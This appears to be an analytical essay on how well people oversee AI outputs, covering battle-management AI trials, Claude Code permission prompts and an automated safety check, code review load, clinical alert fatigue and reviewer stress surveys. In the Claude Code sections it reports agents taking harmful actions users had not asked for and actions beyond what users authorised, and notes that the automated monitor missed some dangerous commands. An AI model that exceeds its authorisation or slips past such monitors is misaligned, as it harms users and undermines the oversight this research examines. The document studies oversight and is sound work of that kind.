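According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), AI tools answered in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams without AI. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. The software was about as accurate as people, but in one case only 70% of its recommendations were valid. The department says a single change to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

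Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team running the exercises, gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the AI produced 10 courses of action in about eight seconds, while the officers produced 3 in 16 minutes. That is about three times as many options, not 30 times as many, so he may have been describing a different tool or problem. He said that not all of the AI's options were viable. For example, it might propose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for clouds that would block the weapon's sensor.

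Finding such mistakes in the largest lists would take a long time. Six thousand solutions for 20 problems is 300 per problem, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to check the solutions to one problem. By Claude's figures, officers could write three plans of their own in about a third of that time. If 30% of the options were invalid, a person who chose without checking could pick any of 90 invalid options among the 300.

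DASH 3, held in the autumn of 2025, used broader problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account by Henley, reports that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard. One officer called some of the AI's proposals "about 80% solutions" that made a good starting point.

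Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) adds several caveats from Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project. The 97% applies to only one of the tools, and its developers had carefully prepared the briefing data for it. The organisers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. Participants also had to read about 20 pages of new material beforehand, which many forgot or misremembered. None of the tools was ready for operational use. The comparison shows how badly people can plan when they are hurried and overloaded, but it probably exaggerates the AI's advantage over officers doing familiar work.

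Reviewers still have something to check when 97% of options are usable. If faults occur independently, about a quarter of ten-option lists will contain at least one unusable option.

These accounts describe the quality of the options, but not how often people chose a good one from the AI's list, rejected a bad one or put off the decision. The exercises therefore address only the first half of the trade-off, whether the list includes a usable option. Henley (2026) reported in September on another two-week round in the series, meant to speed up decisions about attacks.

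### When the right answer is missing

Narrowing a list of options also influences the decision. Suppose an insurer's AI gives low scores to expensive actions, so "pay in full" rarely appears on the list. A clerk who has to choose from that list will underpay some claimants, however careful she is, and the records will show that a person made each decision. She may also have information that the AI lacks, such as what a claimant told her on the phone, and find that the list leaves out the appropriate action.

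Hiding only the AI's mistakes can cause problems too. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which 259 clinicians assessed patients for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. In one condition, the system withheld the AI's potentially harmful predictions. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide what to withhold. A system in real use wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would also hide some correct predictions and show some wrong ones.

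One could answer this objection by adding an "Other" option. Its value depends on how often the right answer is missing and how well people recognise this. Suppose a list contains the right answer 95% of the time, and reviewers who can choose "Other" supply the right answer in 40% of the remaining cases. Their accuracy rises by 0.05 × 0.40, or 2 percentage points. That gain disappears if they wrongly choose "Other" in about 2% of the cases in which they would otherwise have picked the right answer from the list. If the list contains the right answer only 85% of the time, the gain is 6 points, and it disappears if they make this mistake in about 7% of such cases.

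An "Other" option is therefore most useful when the list is unreliable. The picture study's result against it came from new pictures of the same kind as those used to set the cut-off, so the lists were about as reliable as promised. An insurer facing a new type of fraud can't assume that its lists will be. If its clerks have to choose from the list, they will get a claim wrong whenever the right action is missing, and the insurer will have no record of them looking for another. With an "Other" option, a rise in its use would warn the insurer that the lists may be failing. The picture study also counted all mistakes equally, whereas one wrongly refused claim may do more harm than several unnecessary requests for documents.

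People sometimes choose an answer outside the AI's prediction set when they are allowed to. Cresswell and colleagues told participants how often the sets contained the right answer, and participants chose from the sets at almost exactly that rate, between 92% and 99% of the time depending on the task. This doesn't show that they rejected the sets that lacked the right answer, because someone who rejected 8% of the sets at random would also choose from them 92% of the time.

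*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes another method, in which a person first lists the answers they consider possible and the AI then refines the list under rules that limit the harm it can do to the person's original judgment. The reviewer's ideas shape the list from the beginning, but a hurried reviewer would have to do more work before getting any help.

Choosing "Other" also requires more of a reviewer than escalating does. Participants in the picture study who rejected the list had to name the right label themselves, often for a picture that was hard to recognise. A clerk who can send a claim to a colleague only has to suspect that something is missing. The picture study therefore doesn't show that an escalation button would lower accuracy.

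## Records and field tests of review at work

Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%, but the company may have counted prompts differently for the two figures.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through without reading. The rate alone isn't enough to show this, because most commands are probably harmless. If 1 command in 200 deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of commands, and a 97% approval rate would mean users refused too many. We need to know whether users refuse the dangerous commands, which an approval rate doesn't measure.

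Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. Anthropic sees this as evidence that people look harder at plans. That may be so, but a plan also contains many choices, any of which the user may dislike, and rejecting it may be a way to ask for changes. The comparison does show that these users are not too timid or too trusting to refuse.

Many users have also switched off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without one. Anthropic gives figures of 5% for rules that cover every shell command and 43% for rules that cover any command that starts the Python or Node interpreter. The interpreter rules are nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere. It is unclear whether the figures are shares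 of all active users or only of those with a rule, so either 48% or about 24% of active users have given the agent almost unlimited permission in advance.

The 97% covers only the commands that still led to a prompt. At some point, 62% of users have either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips the prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode. A user who thinks checking isn't worth the effort can turn off the prompts once in the settings, which leaves no later approvals to count.

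### A dangerous command in every session

Ordinary logs don't show which commands were dangerous, so Anthropic planted some in a coding study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

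Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automated check, in which an AI model judges each command in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
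| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the check let through. The testers apparently tended to miss the same commands as the check, perhaps because some of them looked harmless. The figure of 943 also assumes that testers would have been just as careful if they had known about the check, but they might well have relied on it and looked less carefully.

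This is better evidence about attention than any approval rate, but Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that the check would become the default on several of its plans. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so a bad command could do them little harm. That may have made them less careful than developers at work, although knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made them more careful.

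The article doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so their 13.6% refusal rate for dangerous ones is hard to interpret. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless commands, the same rate at which ordinary users refuse prompts. Their d′ would be about 0.8, so they would be poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. If they refused only 0.1%, d′ would be about 2, so they would be fairly good at recognising danger but would need very strong evidence before refusing. Clearer descriptions of the commands might help in the first case, but in the second, testers would need a stronger reason to refuse.

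The comparison is also with an average tester, and Anthropic called the check "arguably a regression" in its earlier article for anyone who carefully reviews every action. An earlier version of the check had let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't make them safe. But he notes that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he would like more independent confirmation, especially of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

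Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. Different flagging rates could also distort the comparison. If the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automated ones, the same percentages would mean about 6 harmful manual sessions and 7 harmful automated ones.

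### Fatigue, or a run of safe prompts?

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The overall refusal rate was 13.6%, so if no group did better than 17%, at most about 300 testers saw a dangerous command that late, and at most about 15 of them refused it. The drop is still probably too large to be due to chance.

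Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised the position of the planted command. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been careless from the start, since people who approve without reading get through more prompts. Commands planted late in the session don't seem to have been harder to recognise, because the automated check blocked the same share of planted commands throughout.

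Fatigue could explain the drop, but a long run of safe prompts could also lead people to expect less danger. If a newcomer expects 1 command in 10 to be dangerous, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen 10 past cases, her estimate would fall to 1 in 60 after 50 safe prompts. A developer who has already answered thousands of prompts would hardly change his estimate after 50 more.

If learning causes the decline in refusals, they should fall steeply among newcomers and stay roughly level among experienced users, who would refuse few commands from the start. If fatigue causes it, both groups should get worse at reviewing during a session.

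### How experienced users supervise an agent

People use Claude Code differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on a usage study that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 past sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

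Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each action in advance and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This fits the idea that people save effort where they expect few faults. The change is hard to attribute to tiredness because it happens over hundreds of sessions. But manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the increase may only reflect users who eventually changed the setting. People who complete 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up after 20.

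Interrupting isn't a full substitute for approving in advance. A user has to notice the problem before the damage is done, and half of all work steps last less than about 45 seconds. Users also don't always interrupt because they have caught a fault. In the study, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical information or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow or stuck.

People also supervised complex tasks less than simple ones. Among actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, 87% of those in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some form of human oversight, compared with 67% of those in complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks probably involve more steps, so approving every step would take the user longer.

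### When the code to review doubles

Developers usually submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague reads before they become part of the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

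The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

The percentages hide an increase in the amount of human review. For every 100 pull requests before the growth, the figures work out roughly as follows:

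| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers as a group commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but the volume of pull requests grew much faster, and nine times as many changes got no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This is consistent with people having a fixed capacity for detailed review and approving the rest, as Bartolucci and Vivo's queue model would predict.

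A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it and found nothing wrong, or an AI reviewer may already have raised the obvious points. Late in the period, the company also began to let automated systems approve some pull requests, which accounts for many of the changes that no person reviewed. The records therefore show less human scrutiny per change, but they don't show how much of the decline was the reviewers' own choice.

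He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly. The ratio of bug fixes to new features in authors' follow-up changes was also no higher after AI-written changes than after other changes. But these measures miss faults nobody has noticed yet and code that works but is hard to maintain. The company also decided which pull requests to label as written by AI, and these may have been the safer ones.

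Other records suggest that a few people account for much of the unreviewed code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically lower for pull requests with such traces, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests it comes mainly from prolific contributors whose AI-written changes get little review. An organisation with a low review rate may therefore do better to look at those contributors than to ask everyone to try harder.

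Adding AI reviewers doesn't seem to be enough to relieve human reviewers. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up. However, teams with the worst backlogs may be the most likely to adopt AI review, which would hide any benefit.

### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

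In many clinics, software interrupts clinicians with advice. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City from 2010 to mid-2013. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for instance that a patient was due for a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings. These older alerts mostly followed fixed rules, but the records show how professionals respond when software alerts them thousands of times a year.

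The share of reminders that clinicians accepted was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. If the extra reminders caused the drop, adding a fourth may not increase the number accepted. For example, if a clinician's acceptance rate fell from 25% with three reminders to 17.5% with four, the average number accepted per visit would fall from 0.75 to 0.70.

About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Each increase of 5 percentage points in this share also went with a 10% lower acceptance rate. Clinicians who dismissed a drug warning the first time dismissed 99.9% of its later repeats, which can be sensible if nothing about the patient has changed. Ancker and colleagues didn't judge whether individual dismissals were right, so a low acceptance rate doesn't show that patients came to harm.

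The number of patients or visits per year made no clear difference to acceptance. This is weak evidence that workload is harmless, because the data did not measure time pressure, and a clinician with many visits may work longer hours without being more rushed.

The researchers also tested whether clinicians get used to an alert over time. They followed six new reminders for at least six months each, and the response to only one peaked early and then declined. That reminder was for flu vaccines, which more patients have already had elsewhere as the season goes on. But in an earlier study they cite, the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Clinicians evidently get used to some alerts but not others.

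Too many requests seem to lead developers to approve what the agent proposes, but clinicians to dismiss what the software recommends. Both groups choose the answer that lets them get on with their work. Whether overload makes people defer to the system may therefore depend on which answer takes less effort. If accepting an alert required one click and dismissing it required a written reason, tired clinicians might accept too many.

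Recent research mostly finds that staff dislike frequent alerts. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from devices that track patients' vital signs. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Some staff ignored alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and some switched them off. This doesn't establish fatigue as the cause either, because even well-rested staff have a reason to stop responding to a monitor that sounds many false alarms.

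### Decision fatigue in parole hearings and on a nurses' helpline

The best-known field evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole hearings. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* reports that Danziger and colleagues found prisoners were much more likely to get a favourable decision early in the day, and that the rate recovered after a lunch break. Refusing parole keeps the prisoner in prison, so the result seemed to show that tired judges stick with the status quo, which is a form of deferral.

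Critics argued that the effect was probably much smaller than it looked. The order of cases in such records may not be random. If weak applications tend to come just before a break, favourable decisions will become rarer as the break approaches even if the judges are not tired. Later studies of judges have found evidence both for and against decision fatigue.

The fatigue theory is also hard to test with medical records. Researchers have used it to explain why physicians prescribed more antibiotics later in the day, but also why surgeons recommended fewer operations. If doing more and doing less both count as signs of fatigue, almost any trend during a working day will seem to confirm the theory.

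Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, avoided this by fixing their predictions in advance. They used a registered report, in which the journal accepts the plan before the researchers run the main analysis. They studied nurses on a Swedish medical helpline who rate the urgency of each call on a five-level scale. They predicted that tired nurses would choose their own most common rating more often and give higher ratings on average. A high rating is a safe choice when a nurse doesn't want to ask more questions, and it resembles escalation because it sends the patient on for faster care.

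To separate fatigue from time of day, the researchers compared nurses near the end of a morning shift with colleagues who had just started the afternoon shift and were taking calls during the same hours. The system assigned calls essentially at random. They also compared calls just before and just after breaks in busy periods. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely under no effect as under the predicted effect.

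That factor, called a Bayes factor, depends on how large an effect the researchers considered plausible, so it is stronger evidence against a big effect than against a tiny one. Andersson and colleagues accept that a weaker effect, or one limited to certain settings, could still exist. The two outcomes also don't measure whether the ratings were correct. Tired nurses could have given more ratings that were too high and more that were too low without raising the average.

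The helpline study is still a better test than the parole study, and it makes fatigue a less convincing explanation for the testers' decline after 50 permission prompts. Working most of a helpline shift surely takes more effort than clicking through 50 prompts. But a nurse has to talk to each caller before giving a rating, whereas a tester can approve a command without looking at it. The helpline study can't rule out that repetitive approvals cause a kind of boredom that phone calls do not.

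### What logs reveal about deferral

Waiting times are the closest thing to a measure of deferral in these records. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests waited about 15% longer for a first human response than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to get from that response to a final decision. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, which suggests the extra time was not spent on rework.

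The company's overall figures show how easily a backlog in detailed review can be missed. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of all merged pull requests took at least 66 hours, and that threshold later fell. For pull requests with reviewer comments, the threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the growth. The overall threshold fell because more changes skipped detailed review.

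A long wait can also have several causes that look the same in a log. The reviewer may have opened the change and put it off because it was difficult, or may have been on holiday. Only the first is evidence that hard decisions lead to deferral. Recording when a reviewer first opens an item would help distinguish these cases.

Measures based on finished reviews also leave out the longest delays. Suppose reviewers close 90 of 100 pull requests within a day and leave the other 10 untouched for a month. After a week, the average review time is under a day because it doesn't include the 10 deferred requests. Reid and colleagues want organisations to track the age of the queue, which would show those requests while they are still waiting.

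Logs record some postponed decisions as refusals. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one interviewee described dismissing an alert about a patient's resuscitation status when they opened the chart for another purpose, because updating it "right then is not a priority". In the study by Ancker and colleagues, clinicians accepted about 12% of repeated reminders after dismissing them the first time, so some of those first dismissals may also have been postponements. A "remind me later" button would let researchers count postponements separately.

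Escalation should be easier to record. The Swedish helpline's data include whether a nurse consulted a colleague or an outside expert on each call. Anthropic's published figures don't include this kind of information, so we can't tell how many developers asked a colleague about a command before approving it.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Logs can sometimes show that a proper review was impossible. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), the news organisation ProPublica described a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to find claims where the treatment didn't match the diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off on the denials. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

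Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system speeds up payment for routine procedures and only matches codes, without using artificial intelligence. It also said the review takes place after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. Patients sued the company in California in July 2023, alleging that its doctors had not really reviewed their claims.

The 1.2 seconds is an average. Doctors who signed off on claims in batches may have looked closely at a few and never looked at most of them, but nobody can read 300,000 patient files in 100 hours. But this doesn't show that the doctors were tired or overwhelmed. If the procedure never required them to open a file, they could have been working as the company intended, and rest breaks or smaller caseloads would not have made them read the files.

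## Surveys and measures of stress in reviewers and consumers

Logs such as Cigna's record how long a review took, but not how tired or rushed the reviewer felt. Researchers have tried to find out by asking people and, less often, by measuring their heart rate or skin conductance.

### The "brain fry" survey

In March 2026, the Boston Consulting Group published a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) defines "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or monitoring AI tools too much. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 14% of AI users said they had experienced it. These users described a "buzzing" feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

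Overseeing AI seemed the most tiring way to use it. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that high oversight was associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Bedard told the reporter that people felt "like there were too many decisions to make".

Workers with brain fry also reported 33% more decision fatigue, 11% more minor errors and 39% more major errors, according to The Jerusalem Post. Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* describes minor errors as easy to correct and major ones as having consequences for safety, outcomes or significant decisions. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* instead says that a third of affected workers had decision fatigue, which is probably a misreading of the 33% figure.

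It is unclear what kind of oversight was tiring. ITPro describes it as directly overseeing AI agents, which sounds like the developer's job. Rogelberg gives the example of reading and interpreting text written by a language model, which sounds more like checking a drafted medical report. Brain fry was most common in marketing, at 26%, and least common in legal work. Lawyers check documents as part of their job, so checking alone can't explain the pattern, although they may also use AI less intensively.

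### What the survey can't show

The link with decision fatigue is partly circular, because people who report mental fatigue will tend to report decision fatigue too. The question about brain fry also named AI as the cause, so workers who answered "yes" were blaming AI for their fatigue, and they could be wrong.

The workers reported their own errors. If the figures are total errors rather than errors per task, someone who uses AI to produce 39% more work would make 39% more major errors without becoming any less careful. Conscientious workers may also notice more of their mistakes, while a reviewer who approves a faulty output without reading it usually doesn't know there is an error to report.

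The percentages for effort and fatigue are also hard to interpret. If they compare average ratings, they depend on how the researchers numbered the scale. A rise from 3.00 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5 is a 14% increase, but the same answers on a scale from 0 to 4 would give a 21% increase.

The survey also doesn't establish whether overseeing AI causes exhaustion. Exhausted people may hand more of their work to AI and then have more of it to oversee, or a heavy workload could cause both. Even if all 1,488 workers used AI, only about 208 had brain fry, so the figures for individual professions are based on small numbers. BCG also sells advice on introducing AI, so it has an interest in finding a problem that managers can solve by redesigning work. Independent researchers should repeat the survey before employers rely on its percentages.

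Workers who used AI to spend less time on routine and repetitive tasks reported lower burnout, a state of chronic exhaustion and detachment from work. It is less clear whether they also had less brain fry. Axios reports that using AI this way can reduce brain fry, while ITPro reports that it doesn't necessarily reduce mental fatigue.

The published figures don't include postponed decisions, but one came up in the interviews. A finance director had gone back and forth with an AI tool for so long that they could no longer judge whether the result made sense, so they left it until the next day. This was probably better than approving it. Researchers would learn more about deferral by asking how often people do this, and what happens to the work in the meantime, than by adding another survey question about fatigue.

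### Burnout among radiologists

Liu, Ding and colleagues surveyed 6,726 radiologists in Chinese hospitals for *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (2024). Burnout affected 42.9% of those who regularly or consistently used AI to interpret images, compared with 37.3% of the others. But the AI users also typically interpreted more images a day, 131 compared with 100.

The researchers then weighted the answers to make the two groups more alike, which reduced the gap from 5.6 percentage points to 2.3 (40.9% compared with 38.6%). After weighting, AI users still typically interpreted 120 images a day, compared with 112 for the others, so workload might explain part of the remaining gap. In a separate analysis that adjusted for workload, AI users still had 18% higher odds of burnout, although workload was scored only from 0 to 5.

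Radiologists who used AI more frequently had more burnout. The link was stronger among those who knew less about AI, had less confidence in it or were less interested in using it. This could mean that AI is more stressful for people who don't want it. But the survey took place at a single point in time, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that burned-out radiologists may turn to AI for relief.

*Radiologist burnout*, a later review by Parikh and Lexa (2026), compares this survey with one by Fang and colleagues, who found less burnout among Chinese radiologists who had used AI for longer. Parikh and Lexa consider the evidence inconclusive. The two results may be compatible, because this survey concerns how often people use AI and Fang's concerns how many years they have used it. Radiologists who found AI exhausting may also have stopped using it or left the profession, so those who remained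 would look healthier.

### It depends what the review replaces

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies with 2,885 participants. The most encouraging results came from AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. Across three studies, the odds of burnout fell by about half after clinicians started using one. These clinicians were volunteers and the studies had no control groups, but a randomised trial with 238 physicians also found a lower workload.

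Results for AI that interprets images or sends alerts were mixed. Radiologists who used AI on prostate scans took 23.1 minutes per case, compared with 15.7 without it, although their workload ratings didn't change reliably. A system that warned staff about possible sepsis raised their average workload score from 43 to 57. In a simulation, a decision aid for pediatricians nearly halved the mental demand they reported.

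A physician still has to check AI-written notes, so these results don't show that review is always more tiring than doing the work. Checking a draft may be easier than writing one after a long day. A sepsis alert, by contrast, adds checking but removes little existing work. This fits BCG's finding about repetitive tasks and suggests that employers should ask what a new review duty replaces. But none of the 21 studies used a validated questionnaire to measure the burden of checking AI outputs separately from the rest of the job.

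### Content moderators

Content moderators work at a pace closer to that of a busy reviewer. They decide whether to remove posts flagged by users or AI systems, often within 10 to 30 seconds and sometimes thousands of times per shift. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company and found that 24.4% had moderate to severe psychological distress and 28.8% had low wellbeing. The rate of moderate to severe distress was higher, at 34.6%, in earlier surveys conducted anonymously online, perhaps because distressed moderators were more likely to answer.

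Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, but moderators who saw it weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who saw it less often.

The analysis didn't compare moderators with different deadlines or caseloads, so it is evidence about the effects of what moderators see rather than how fast they work. An insurance clerk who makes as many decisions might feel bored or hurried, but wouldn't have the same reason to be traumatised. Half of the moderators who had moved from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing.

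The results are more relevant to people who test AI systems for harmful outputs. *When Testing AI Tests Us* draws on research about moderators to suggest how employers could protect these testers. In one of the studies it cites, moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, but those who used mental health services were not. People in greater distress may be more likely to seek help, so this doesn't show that the services were useless.

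### Heart rate and skin conductance

Physical measurements avoid some of the problems of questionnaires. Skin conductance rises when people sweat slightly, and the variation in time between heartbeats tends to fall when they are under strain. But both also respond to effort and excitement, so neither is a direct measure of stress.

*Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025) found no significant change in heart rate, heart-rate variability or skin conductance when people used the AI assistant Copilot. However, the participants were using AI to do tasks and did not have to supervise it through a long shift.

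*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) found that when software developers worked without AI, larger momentary jumps in skin conductance went with worse performance, while a higher overall level went with better performance. Neither link appeared when they used AI. Frequent blinking went with worse performance when they used AI and better performance when they didn't. The researchers compared several signals at several stages of the task, so some of these links may have arisen by chance, and an employer couldn't use a wristband to tell which reviewers are about to miss a fault.

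The task closest to supervising automation was in a flight simulator. In *Physiological activation regimes reveal distinct autonomic mechanisms underlying operational performance*, Di Pompeo, Tritto and colleagues (2026) recorded the heartbeats of 42 people. Twenty tracked a target and monitored the aircraft's systems, and the other 22 also had extra tasks meant to cause stress. Because the extra tasks also added work, the comparison can't fully separate stress from workload. The participants also weren't judging an AI's proposals.

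Physiological measurements of stress are uncommon even in factories, where people have worked beside machines for much longer. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* reviewed 46 studies of people working with collaborative robots. Only six used heart-rate variability to detect stress, and five used skin conductance. An obvious gap remains because none of these studies measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in people who approve or reject AI outputs all day.

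### Acute stress in the laboratory

Psychologists can cause brief stress, for instance by making people give a speech to unfriendly judges. *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Starcke and Brand, 2016) combined 32 sets of results with 1,829 participants. Stressed people took more risks, pursued rewards more and made slightly worse decisions, with an average effect of 0.17 standard deviations. A randomly chosen stressed person would score worse than a randomly chosen unstressed person about 55% of the time. The effect was larger, at 0.26, in tasks where taking risks was a bad strategy, and practically absent in the others.

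An older experiment is more relevant to a reviewer with a list of options. Keinan (1987), in *Decision Making Under Stress*, gave 101 students multiple-choice problems and threatened some of them with electric shocks. Although there was no time limit, the threatened students more often answered before looking at all the options, and they looked through them less systematically. A frightened reviewer might likewise choose the second of fifteen actions without reading the rest, even with plenty of time.

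Neither work measured deferral. Keinan's students had to solve the problems, and the experiments that Starcke and Brand combined mostly used gambling tasks in which participants had to choose. The results suggest that stress can make people decide too early, but a student who can't postpone an answer may behave differently from a physician who can call a colleague. Reviewers may also be stressed for months, much longer than the few minutes typical of laboratory experiments.

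### How reviewers differ from shoppers

No study appears to compare shoppers directly with people who review AI outputs, so the differences below are reasons to be careful with consumer research rather than measured effects.

| | Shopper | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose outcome is at stake** | Usually their own | Often a patient's, a customer's or an employer's |
| **Who sets the pace** | Mostly the shopper | Often the employer, the queue or the AI system |
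| **Whether they may walk away** | Yes, by buying nothing | Rarely, because someone has to deal with the output |
| **How often they decide** | A few times per visit | Up to thousands of times per shift |
| **Who assigns blame** | Mostly the shopper | Managers, courts, patients or the public |
| **Whether feedback arrives** | Usually, once they use the product | Often late or never for a missed fault |
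| **What they fear** | Regret and wasted money | Responsibility for harm to others |

Some reviewers don't fit the right-hand column. A developer who uses a coding agent on a personal project sets their own pace, bears the loss from a mistake and can stop at any time. Apart from the number of decisions, this developer has more in common with a shopper than with a physician.

### Choosing for somebody else

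In *Effects of Self–Other Decision Making on Regulatory Focus and Choice Overload*, Polman (2012) compared people choosing for themselves with people choosing for others. In six studies, those who chose for themselves were less satisfied after choosing from many options than from few, while those who chose for others were more satisfied. He argued that people focus on avoiding mistakes when they choose for themselves and on possible gains when they choose for others. If reviewers respond like people choosing for others, the usual advice to shorten their lists could be wrong.

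There are good reasons to doubt that Polman's findings apply to reviewers. Reviewers are there to catch mistakes and may be blamed for missing them, so they could be even more concerned than shoppers with avoiding errors. Polman measured satisfaction, and a reviewer can be satisfied with the wrong action. The overload he found among people choosing for themselves isn't typical either, since the average effect in the larger analysis of choice experiments was near zero. Physicians also choose for others, and the three teams that gave them more drugs to choose from got conflicting results.

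### Pace, leaving and repetition

The evidence on pace is indirect. In the BCG survey, employees who thought their company expected more output because of AI reported more fatigue. *Between automation and alienation*, an opinion article about radiologists, argues that employers may turn the time AI saves into higher targets. This is plausible, but the survey can't show whether higher expectations cause fatigue or tired employees notice them more.

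Whether people can leave a decision unmade matters for how researchers measure deferral, because a shopper who buys nothing has finished, while a clerk who puts a claim aside still has to deal with it later. Coding-agent users can switch off permission prompts, but the agent then keeps working without their approval.

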